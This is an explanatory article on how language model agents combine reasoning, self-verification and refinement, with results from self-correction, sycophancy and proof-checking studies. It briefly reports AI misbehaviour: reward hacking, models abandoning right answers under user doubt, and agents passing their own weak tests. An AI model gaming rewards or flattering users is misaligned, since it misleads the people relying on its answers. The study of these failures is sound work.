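# Reasoning, verification and refinement in language model agents: how they combine and how they fail

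## The three activities and the loop they form

A language model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works on a task over many steps. It calls tools, such as a web search or a command line, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and mathematicians use them to look for proofs. An agent can make mistakes at many points in a long task, so most agents combine three activities. Reasoning is writing the intermediate steps that lead to an answer or an action. Verification is judging whether an answer, a step or an action is correct. Refinement is changing the answer in response to that judgment. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) assigns these activities to a reasoner, a verifier and a refiner, and notes that a single model can fill all three roles.

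On its own, the model only continues text. The program around it, called the harness, does everything else. It builds the model's input, runs its tools, schedules checks and decides when to stop. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), the formula "agent = model + harness" spread in early 2026 through a series of articles for LangChain, a maker of agent software. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives the example of the coding product Claude Code, which is the harness for the model Claude. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) says a harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, when validation runs and when execution may stop. Much of an agent's apparent carefulness may therefore come from settings in ordinary code.

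### One task from draft to stop

Web applications often start faster than the databases they depend on. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to write a short script that waits for the database. The script should try to reach the database once a second and, when it responds, print a message and run a command.

The agent reads the existing startup files and drafts a script with its own small parser to split the database's address into a machine name, a port number and a database name. It tries the script on an address with an explicit port and gets the error `database "db:5432" does not exist`. From this the agent works out that its parser has put the machine and port where the database name belongs, so it replaces the parser with a standard database library. Then it runs the script again, checks that the waiting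 loop and the final command both work, and stops.

Rereading the draft might or might not have revealed the fault. The failed connection confirmed the fault because it was external feedback, which is information about correctness that the model did not produce itself.

In pseudocode the loop is short:

```
answer = reason(task)
for round = 0, 1, 2, ...
    report = verify(task, answer)      # what to check, and who checks
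    if stop(report, round):            # when the loop ends
        return answer, or abstain
    message = select(report)           # what the reviser learns
    answer = refine(task, answer, message)
```

The comments mark four decisions. One is what to check. A verifier can check only the final result or each step along the way, and the two approaches can disagree. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a correct final state can coexist with harmful actions earlier in the run. Who does the checking is important enough to discuss separately below.

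The message to the reviser can be as brief as the word "failed". In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave coding agents one chance to repair work that had failed hidden tests, which the agents never see. Depending on the model, agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes when told only that verification had failed, and between a quarter and a half when the message named the failing test. *WebAnything* (2026), a system that rebuilds websites as practice environments for agents, sends back the affected page, the action, the expected and observed outcomes, and the supporting evidence. If the evidence cannot establish what should have happened, the system collects more before any editing begins.

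The last decision is when to stop. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that this should depend on verification rather than the model's confidence, so the loop can stop when the required checks pass, when further attempts no longer improve the result, or when a person needs to review it. Ke and colleagues describe "over-refinement", in which an agent stops too late and its revisions make the answer worse. If the agent runs out of rounds without a passing check, it can abstain by reporting that it has no answer it can support, instead of submitting its latest draft.

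### Where the verifier's evidence comes from

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance) or report a fault in a correct one (a false alarm). Luo and colleagues measured both errors for ten agents on command-line tasks. They reconstructed each agent's first complete solution, ran the official grader on it, and compared the grade with the conclusion of the agent's own checks. The agents checked their work in 99.5% of runs. Their checks passed about 90% of the correct solutions but caught only 61% of the wrong ones.

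At those rates, a pass is weak evidence that a solution is correct. Suppose 30 of 100 first drafts are correct. A verifier with these rates passes about 27 of them and about 27 of the 70 wrong drafts, so about half of the drafts that pass are correct. The measured figure was similar, at 52%. An error report was much more informative, since 93% of the solutions that drew one were wrong.

How often a verifier errs should depend a lot on what evidence it has, and verifiers sort fairly naturally on that basis:

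- The same model can check its own answer (a self-verifier). Without tools, it has only the task, the answer and whatever it already believed when it wrote the answer.
- A fresh instance of that model, in a new conversation, does not have the earlier reasoning in front of it. It has the same training, though, and probably many of the same blind spots. A harness can tighten the separation. In *WebAnything* the verifier examines a frozen copy in a separate context, collects its own results, and cannot edit what it is judging.
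- Another model brings different training. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes verifiers from the solver's own model family from those of a different family. Simply adding a second model is no guarantee. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a model reviewing its own work scored 27.1% on F1, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, while reviewers from other models ranged from 24.0% to 32.3%. Which reviewer it was seemed to matter more than its being a different one.
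- Program execution supplies facts about behaviour. Compilers, type checkers and tests all belong here. The facts are only as relevant as the test, and agents often write the tests themselves.
- A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by its rules. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists Lean beside code execution among the tools of a harness for mathematics.
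- A person can judge whether the result is what anyone wanted, which may differ from the specification, the statement of what was asked. People are also slow and expensive.

Ke and colleagues count a second model acting as judge as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot alter the judge's output. That is a sensible boundary, but a judge outside the agent's control may still lack independent evidence if it reads only what the first model wrote. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats this sharing of information between worker and verifier as the central difficulty of verification.

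### How the loop developed

Around 2020, people usually prompted a language model by showing it a few questions with only their answers, then asking a new one. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added worked steps between each example question and its answer. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model wrongly answered 27 when the example gave only an answer, but when the same example included the steps, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. Including the steps more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of school word problems. Replacing the steps with a row of dots gave no such gain, and neither did placing them after the answer, so the written steps themselves seem to have helped.

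The method doesn't check those steps. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong answers and judged 46% of the chains almost correct, except for a slip in arithmetic or one missing step. A decent check might catch such errors.

Chain-of-thought prompting also limits the model to what it remembers. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) alternates written thoughts with actions, each of which returns an observation. For factual questions, the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues then removed one component of the method at a time, testing Google's PaLM-540B on four tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that need several articles to answer, Fever contains claims to check, ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop.

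| Prompt | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld (best prompt) | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% | 45% | 30.1% |
| Both | 27.4% | 60.9% | 71% | 40.0% |

ReAct, which combines reasoning and acting, beats acting alone on every benchmark but does slightly worse than reasoning alone on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues labelled 200 HotpotQA runs by hand, half of them with wrong answers, and found that looking things up made the model invent less but introduced other errors. Invented facts or steps accounted for 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. Among correct answers, 14% of the reasoning-only runs relied on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of those of reasoning alone. This category includes an error specific to ReAct,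 in which the model gets stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures followed a search that returned nothing useful. The remaining 28–29% of each method's failures were right answers in the wrong wording.

The best scores on both question sets came from switching between methods. On Fever, for instance, the system sampled 21 reasoning-only answers and used their agreement as a crude verifier, turning to ReAct if fewer than half agreed. This raised accuracy to 64.6%.

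*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) raises a serious objection to the ALFWorld result. It varied the prompts and concluded that the gains came from how closely the worked examples resembled the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms hurt performance. This weakens ReAct as evidence that written thoughts improve planning. It matters less for the hand-labelled failures, which concern a different task and what went wrong in it.

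Neither method goes back over a finished answer. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model draft, criticise its draft and revise, for up to four rounds, with all earlier drafts and criticism in view. Gains were large where quality is partly a matter of taste: preference scores for GPT-4's dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6. On mathematics GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. The trouble was the checking, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths problems was that "everything looks good". When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain exceeded five points. (Later work raised broader doubts about self-correction.)

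Specific feedback also helped, but much more on some tasks than on others. When the model had to reverse the sentiment of a text, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. When it had to speed up code, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 cases in which refinement had not helped. In 61% of them the feedback proposed the wrong fix, in 33% it misplaced the error, and in only 6% the feedback was good but the model applied it incorrectly.

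*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) added memory across attempts. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third call to a model produces a short explanation of what went wrong, which the actor reads before trying again. For programming, the evaluator ran up to six tests that the model had written. GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a set of small Python problems, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP, a similar set. The self-written tests explain much of the difference. When a program passed all of them, it was still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, and accepting a wrong program ends the loop before the error can be fixed.

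In all of these systems, the prompts and the harness implement the loop. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) moved part of it into the model through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. The reward for an early version, R1-Zero, depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format, and the model was given no instruction on how to reason. Over training, its reasoning grew longer and began to include checks, second thoughts (often after the word "wait") and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-AI kept neural networks out of the grading because of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the score is meant to measure.

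A model that already checks itself may gain little from a harness that also makes it act. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on 198 graduate-level science questions, alone and inside each of three harnesses. With each harness, the model solved 8 to 13 questions that it had missed alone, but missed 18 to 36 that it had answered correctly alone.

### What to expect when an activity is missing

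Reflexion includes an early experiment that removes parts of the loop, using 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full loop solved 68%. Without tests, the score fell to 52% because the agent could not tell when a program was already correct and introduced errors by changing it. With tests but no written explanation of the failure, the score was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. The tests caught errors, but the revisions did not reflect them. A difference of eight points is only four problems, so these results are suggestive at most.

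Shinn and colleagues did not try removing refinement. The nearest evidence is from Luo and colleagues, whose agents repaired only 49% of the errors that their own checks had exposed (24% to 76%, depending on the model). Repair rates had a correlation of 0.98 with final accuracy, though stronger models would presumably do better at both.

The table lists what these results suggest would happen in a loop that lacks one activity entirely. The entries are expectations to check against the later cases. Real systems more often have a weak version of an activity than none.

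| Missing activity | What the agent still does | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Tries, learns that it failed, tries again | Blind retries: new attempts that do not address the cause of the failure |
| Verification | Drafts and perhaps revises, with no sound basis for either keeping or changing the answer | Confident error: a wrong answer delivered as finished |
| Refinement | Drafts and finds faults | Known faults left in place |

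## Asking a model to check its own answers

The easiest verifier to add is the model that wrote the answer, since checking takes only another prompt. Self-Refine had already struggled with this on mathematics, where the model approved nearly everything it had written. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that could correct its own answer wouldn't give the right one first. They studied "intrinsic self-correction", in which a model reviews and revises its work without external feedback.

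### The 2023 experiments

The model answers a question, reviews its answer and describes any problems, then answers again in light of that review. Each step uses a separate prompt, so one round takes three calls to the model and two rounds take five.

Huang and colleagues chose three question sets on which earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. GSM8K contains 1,319 school word problems, CommonSenseQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and the third set was 100 questions from HotpotQA, which the models had to answer from memory. They ran the loop in two versions. In the first, the harness compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as one was right. In the second, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

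| Model and questions | First answer | With the answer key | Alone, one round | Alone, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% |

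These scores are out of date, since the models are from 2023 and leading models now have little difficulty with school word problems, but the contrast between the columns is still useful. Accuracy rose in every row with the answer key, but without it accuracy never rose and usually fell. Reflexion's reported gains on HotpotQA had also relied on an answer key.

The answer key helps mainly by keeping the model from revising answers that are already right. It also tells the model when an answer is wrong, which rules out one option on a multiple-choice question, so even a guess has better odds the second time. Huang and colleagues point out that anyone who has the answer key has little need of the model.

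In two GPT-3.5 transcripts, a prompt to find problems with the previous answer led the model to correct a real mistake in one case and report a nonexistent one in the other. In the first, a host has invited 16 people, a quarter of whom won't come, and wants 0.75 gift bags per invited guest at $2 each. The model subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18. After the prompt, it found the mistake and corrected the total to $24. In the second, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but after the same prompt it reported a mistake in its calculation.

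An instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some, so the wording may be partly to blame. Huang and colleagues tested two other models with three prompts worded more neutrally, including one that said the answer could be either correct or incorrect. After one round of self-correction, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to between 43.5% and 58.0%, depending on the wording. GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 91.5% to between 88.0% and 91.0%. GPT-4-Turbo was tested on a sample of 200 questions, so its drop amounts to between one and seven questions, and it is as fair to conclude that self-correction did almost nothing as that it did harm.

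### Voting at the same price

A loop that calls the model nine times should do better than other methods that use nine calls. The obvious alternative is majority voting, often called self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times independently and the harness submits the most common answer without a review step.

Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers before answering again. They used three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K, where a single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

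| Responses used | Majority voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

Debate does better than a single answer and slightly better than a vote among three answers, which was the comparison in the original debate paper. But it does worse than voting when both methods use the same number of answers. The second round of debate added nothing, whereas three more votes added 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate's gains come from a kind of voting in which the models do the counting, rather than from criticism. Voting requires the harness to detect when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers and hard for proofs or long programs.

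Some reported gains from self-correction came from unclear initial prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback prompt made it clear that every word had to appear. In the original results, self-correction raised the share of words included from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model included 81.8% of the words on its first attempt, and a round of self-correction then lowered the share to 75.1%.

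Something similar probably explains why self-correction works better on bias than on arithmetic. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, asked Mistral-7B, a small model, questions that invite a stereotype but can't be answered from the accompanying passage. Repeated instructions to avoid bias raised its accuracy on questions about age from 58.6% to 87.0%. Yet on four of six kinds of bias, the model became worse at saying which group the passage stereotyped. The right answer to all of these questions is "unknown", so a prompt that pushes every answer towards it corrects wrong answers and leaves right ones alone, without the model having to tell them apart. Arithmetic problems don't share a single right answer, so a prompt can't correct them this way.

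### Two rates that decide the outcome

Whether another round helps depends on two numbers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before the round. Suppose that a share *k* of the right answers survives it and that a share *c* of the wrong answers gets repaired. The right answers afterwards are the survivors plus the repairs:

*a′* = *ka* + *c*(1 − *a*)

Accuracy stops moving when *a′* equals *a*. Putting *a* on both sides and collecting terms gives *a*(1 − *k* + *c*) = *c*, so accuracy settles at

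*a*\* = *c* / (1 − *k* + *c*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *a′* − *a*\* = (*k* − *c*)(*a* − *a*\*), so each round multiplies the remaining distance to the settling point by *k* − *c*. The starting accuracy affects how long the accuracy takes to settle, but not the value it settles at.

The table shows, for two values of *k*, what happens to a model that starts with 80% of its answers right and corrects a tenth of the wrong ones in each round.

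| Round | *k* = 0.95, *c* = 0.10 | *k* = 0.99, *c* = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 78.0% | 81.2% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 82.3% |
| 5 | 72.6% | 84.8% |
| 10 | 69.3% | 87.5% |
| Settling point | 66.7% | 90.9% |

Of every 100 answers, 80 start right and 20 start wrong. In the first round, both versions correct two wrong answers, but the version with *k* = 0.95 makes four right answers wrong, while the version with *k* = 0.99 does this to fewer than one. The gap in accuracy between the two versions eventually reaches 24 points.

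A round of checking improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is larger than (1 − *k*)*a*, where *a* is the accuracy before the round, *c* is the fraction of wrong answers corrected, and *k* is the fraction of right answers kept. At 80% accuracy, right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so *c* has to be more than four times 1 − *k*. At 95%, it has to be more than nineteen times as large. A stronger model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix, so a reviewer that helps a weak solver can easily harm a strong one.

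The verifier must catch a wrong answer and the reviser must then fix it, so *c* is the product of those two chances. A right answer is lost only if a false alarm leads to a harmful revision. Luo and colleagues' command-line agents caught 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they caught, which makes *c* about 0.30. They raised false alarms on about 10% of their right solutions, so *k* was at least 0.90. At those rates, accuracy would settle at 75% or higher. Unlike GPT-3.5, which could only reread its arithmetic, these agents could run their programs.

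The formula also accounts for the answer-key column in Huang and colleagues' results. A harness that stops at every right answer sets *k* to 1, and the settling point becomes *c*/*c*, or 100%, however poor the reviser is, as long as it sometimes succeeds. (A sound external checker, such as one for formal proofs, gives the same protection to any answer it can certify.)

Constant rates are a simplification, because the easiest errors probably get fixed first, in which case *c* falls from round to round. Llama-2's scores on GSM8K, under the first of the three neutral wordings, went from 62.0% to 43.5% to 36.5%, which matches *k* of about 0.58 and *c* of about 0.20 and points to a settling point near 32%. This match is weak evidence for the formula, since two free rates can nearly always reproduce two changes. GPT-3.5's scores on CommonSenseQA are harder to fit, because they fell from 75.8% to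 38.1% and then rose to 41.8%. Fixed rates could produce this only if *c* were larger than *k*, meaning that wrong answers were more likely to become right than right answers were to stay right. More likely, the rates changed between rounds. The formula is useful for working out whether a loop will raise or lower accuracy, but less useful for predicting a score ten rounds ahead.

### Finding an error and fixing it

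A low repair rate could mean that the model can't find its errors, or that it finds them but can't fix them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle and marked the first faulty step in each chain. For four kinds, at least three people without special expertise read every chain, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the marking for the fifth.

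A model's final answer can still be correct when one of its reasoning steps is wrong. In one example, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It left "hypochlorite" out of the list in the fourth step of its reasoning, but included it in the right place in the final answer.

Models were poor at finding the faults. The best, GPT-4, named the first faulty step (or correctly reported that there was none) in 39.8% of chains when it read the whole chain at once, and in 52.9% when it judged each step separately. GPT-3.5 scored 10% to 15%. But when models checked step by step, they also reported faults more often in chains that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that this is because judging each step gives a model more chances to go wrong. For example, a verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps will reject about 46% of sound chains that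 are twelve steps long.

For the second test, Tyen and colleagues gave the harness the location of the first fault. The harness discarded that step and everything after it, resampled the step from PaLM 2 with some randomness until it got a different version, and let the model continue from there. The prompt did not explain the fault. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a step chosen at random.

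The results include measured values of *k* and *c* for one round. The last two columns below apply the formula to these values, assuming the rates stay the same in later rounds. Tyen and colleagues did not test this assumption.

| Puzzle | *k*, true location | *c*, true location | Settling point, true location | Settling point, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 0.89 | 0.24 | 68% | 43% |
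| Tracking shuffled objects | 0.93 | 0.44 | 87% | 75% |
| Logical deduction | 0.89 | 0.37 | 76% | 62% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 1.00 | 0.18 | 100% | 54% |
| Closing brackets in order | 0.93 | 0.18 | 73% | 24% |

Knowing the location of the error helped on every puzzle. It repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, roughly twice as many as a random location did on most puzzles and more than three times as many on brackets. It also made some right answers wrong, because rewriting a faulty step can change the result of a chain that had reached the right answer anyway. Tyen and colleagues do the same calculation for a single round of the shuffled-objects puzzle and find that a model that starts at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The values of *k* are uncertain because four of the puzzles had only 45 right answers each, and the 100% for arithmetic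 means only that all 45 of its right answers stayed right.

The title's claim that models "can correct" errors is slightly overstated. Even when models were told exactly where the error was, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every puzzle. On these short, artificial tasks, finding errors was a bigger obstacle than fixing them, which fits Self-Refine's finding that bad feedback caused most failed revisions. On longer software tasks, fixing errors can be just as hard as finding them, as it was for Luo and colleagues' agents.

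Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of different accuracy and found that on most puzzles the gains from correction exceeded the losses once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They then trained a small model to find errors on four of the five puzzles and tested it on the fifth, holding out each puzzle in turn. The small model beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%, well below the level needed in the simulation.

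### What a bare challenge does

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied what happens when the user expresses doubt about an answer without asking the model to review it. In their FlipFlop experiment, a model answers a question with a fixed set of possible answers, the user replies with a phrase such as "Are you sure?", and the model confirms or changes its answer. They ran 67,640 of these conversations with ten models, seven tasks and five phrases.

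The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The phrasing mattered a great deal:

| Challenge | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers abandoned | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | −7.2 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | −8.1 |
| User claims a doctorate in linguistics and disagrees | 43.9% | 57.8% | −17.9 |
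| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | −22.8 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | −22.9 |

None of these phrases contains evidence about the question, but the models evidently treated disagreement as evidence, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. However, all ten models abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, which suggests they had some ability to distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones.

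That sensitivity was too weak to prevent a net loss of accuracy. GPT-4 initially got 88.4% of its answers right and abandoned 10.4% of those, which lowered its accuracy by about 9.2 points. It also abandoned 30.3% of its wrong answers, which could raise accuracy by at most 3.5 points, and by less if some of the new answers were also wrong. The expected loss is therefore at least 5.7 points, and the measured loss was 6.4. These figures are averages over several tasks, so they match only roughly. A model three times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one can still lose accuracy if most of its initial answers are right.

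Education research cited by Laban and colleagues suggests that people who change their exam answers usually improve their scores. People may do better than models partly because they normally choose which answers to revisit. Training also seems to reduce the problem in models. Fine-tuning one small model on artificial conversations of this kind reduced its loss of accuracy by 60%.

### Newer models as checkers

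A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 has already checked its work before it answers, so a review prompt in these experiments asks for a second check. Its "wait" passages grew along with its accuracy, but this doesn't show that they corrected anything, because the model might have reached the right answer first and then confirmed it. Telling these apart would mean recording which answer the model favoured before and after each passage, which amounts to measuring *k* and *c* inside the reasoning. Developers can also train a model to assess its own work instead of prompting it to do so.

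Models still raise false alarms. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software vocabulary and made a false version of each, either by deleting a qualifying phrase or by swapping in related but wrong words. They then asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether each definition was correct. All five were better at spotting false definitions than at accepting true ones, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Most tended to look for faults or even invent them. Opus 4.6, by contrast, often noticed a problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. Explicit reasoning did not consistently help the models.

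Some of those false alarms are debatable. For example, the standard's definition of a hyperparameter covers only variables that set a neural network's structure and training. Other kinds of machine learning also have hyperparameters, so a reader could reasonably reject the definition as too narrow, but Ejaz and colleagues count any such rejection as an error. Even so, a reviser that acted on each of these objections would damage a lot of acceptable text, which corresponds to a low *k* in the two-rate model.

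The most striking progress has come in finding errors in research papers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026) needed a way to check 1,000 economics papers that AI had generated between January and April 2026. Each paper estimated the effect of a policy, such as a tax or a subsidy. They catalogued the mistakes such papers can contain, calling the catalogue CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), and built a benchmark that measures recall, the share of known errors that a verifier finds.

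According to a September 2026 report, the first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 99% in July. The cheapest way of finding half of the errors also became about 90 times cheaper within a year. The 2023 results are therefore weak evidence that today's models can't find mistakes.

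The 99% recall, however, applies only to papers with a single error. Recall drops when a paper contains several errors, as flawed drafts often do. If a verifier found each error independently 99% of the time, it would find both errors in a two-error paper about 98% of the time, so a marked drop means that the errors interfere with one another. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had run the multiple-error test on 18 combinations of model and settings, compared with 80 for the single-error test, and had not yet included all of the newest models.

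Recall also doesn't measure false alarms, so a verifier that objected to every sentence would have perfect recall. To measure precision, the share of reported errors that are real, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge the findings of an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they selected it. The 99% recall and the precision result therefore come from different verifiers and can't be combined into a single estimate of reliability. The models' stated confidence was too poorly calibrated to decide which papers a person could safely skip.

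Precision is hard to measure. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, describes SPOT, which contains 83 published papers with 91 errors that their authors have acknowledged. SPOT counts any finding that doesn't match its list of errors as a false alarm, so a verifier loses points for finding a real error nobody had noticed. The survey documents such a case. FLAWS, another benchmark in the survey, inserts errors that undermine a paper's claims. The locations of these errors are certain, but the errors may be unlike those that researchers make by accident.

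Results are less encouraging in mathematics than in economics. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) collected 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error, and tested whether verifiers could locate that error in the full proof. The task was very difficult, though the paper's own method found more errors with fewer false alarms than the alternatives. The paper appeared in May, two months before the model that reached 99% on CRED, so progress in those two months may explain some of the difference. The errors also differ, because CRED's verifiers look for catalogued kinds of mistake, whereas a gap in a new proof may not resemble any known kind.

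In both tests, the verifier reads someone else's work. This removes one source of trouble in the 2023 experiments, where the model's own reasoning appeared in the conversation just before the request to criticise it. High recall on other people's papers makes good self-checking more plausible but doesn't measure it.

### Judgments without an error to find

Researchers often have to choose between options that contain no definite mistake, such as two projects they could pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four experienced researchers scored each group of them. The researchers first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

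Estimated agreement among the expert researchers was only 53% before discussion and rose to 68% for revised preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. This left 92 pairs with estimated agreement of 77%, which serves as the human score. A stricter estimate, based on only the 50 of these pairs that another researcher had scored in full, is 83%.

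The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite leading general tests of agents.

Part of the shortfall may come from how the test presents its questions. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how closely a proposal addressed it. The labels are also a somewhat doubtful standard, because they record what experts preferred after reading and discussion, and no one carried out the projects to see which turned out better. A commenter on the forum version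 of *TASTE* objected that the judges did not have enough resources to form a considered opinion.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them choose a series of experiments for each. A separate coding agent ran each experiment and returned the result, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. The baseline was the best attempt at each problem by any of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 beat this baseline, reaching the same level with less than half the compute for experiments (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37).

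The two tests use different models and measure different skills, so the gap between them can't be explained by feedback alone. But in TasteVal, a model that chooses a poor experiment sees a disappointing result and can take it into account in its next choice, while a model that picks the weaker proposal in TASTE gets no feedback that would lead it to reconsider.

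## A prompted loop on the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points, and must prove their answers. Majority voting is of little use here, because a model can reach the right answer with an invalid proof. Huang and Yang (2025) reported in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* that a loop built from prompts alone solved five of the six problems from 2025. The same model wrote, checked and corrected each proof, with no extra training, web search or code. This appears to contradict the 2023 self-correction experiments, led by a different Huang, in which self-review mostly made answers worse.

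### The six steps

1. The model drafts a solution. The prompt asks for rigour above all, and tells the model to present a partial result it can prove if it can't find a complete solution.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. Under a separate verifier prompt, the model goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report, which lists each issue with its location and an explanation.
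4. Optionally, the model reviews the bug report and deletes any issue that isn't real.
5. The model corrects the solution using the report, and the harness returns to step 3. If the model disagrees with an item, it rewrites the passage to make a misreading less likely, much as an author might respond to a mistaken referee.
6. The harness accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times and rejects one that keeps drawing serious objections.

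The harness runs this whole procedure several times per problem, each time from a new draft.

Step 2 exists because the amount of reasoning a model can do in one call is limited. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models tested, can use at most 32,768 tokens (word fragments) for reasoning per call, and proving even a trivial fact can take a few thousand. It almost always reached the limit during step 1. Huang and Yang read some of the first drafts and found their quality "pretty low", but saw noticeable improvement after step 2, before any verification.

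### Errors, gaps and a ban on repairs

The verifier prompt divides issues into two kinds. A critical error breaks the chain of logic. One of the prompt's examples is inferring A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. (This fails when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0, because 5 − 3 is less than 4 − 0.) A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may well be true but whose argument is incomplete.

The verifier handles critical errors and gaps differently. After a critical error, it skips everything that depends on the faulty step but still checks independent parts of the proof, such as the other cases in a case analysis. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and checks the rest of the proof. The reviser can therefore use one report to determine whether the plan has failed or only needs a better argument in one place.

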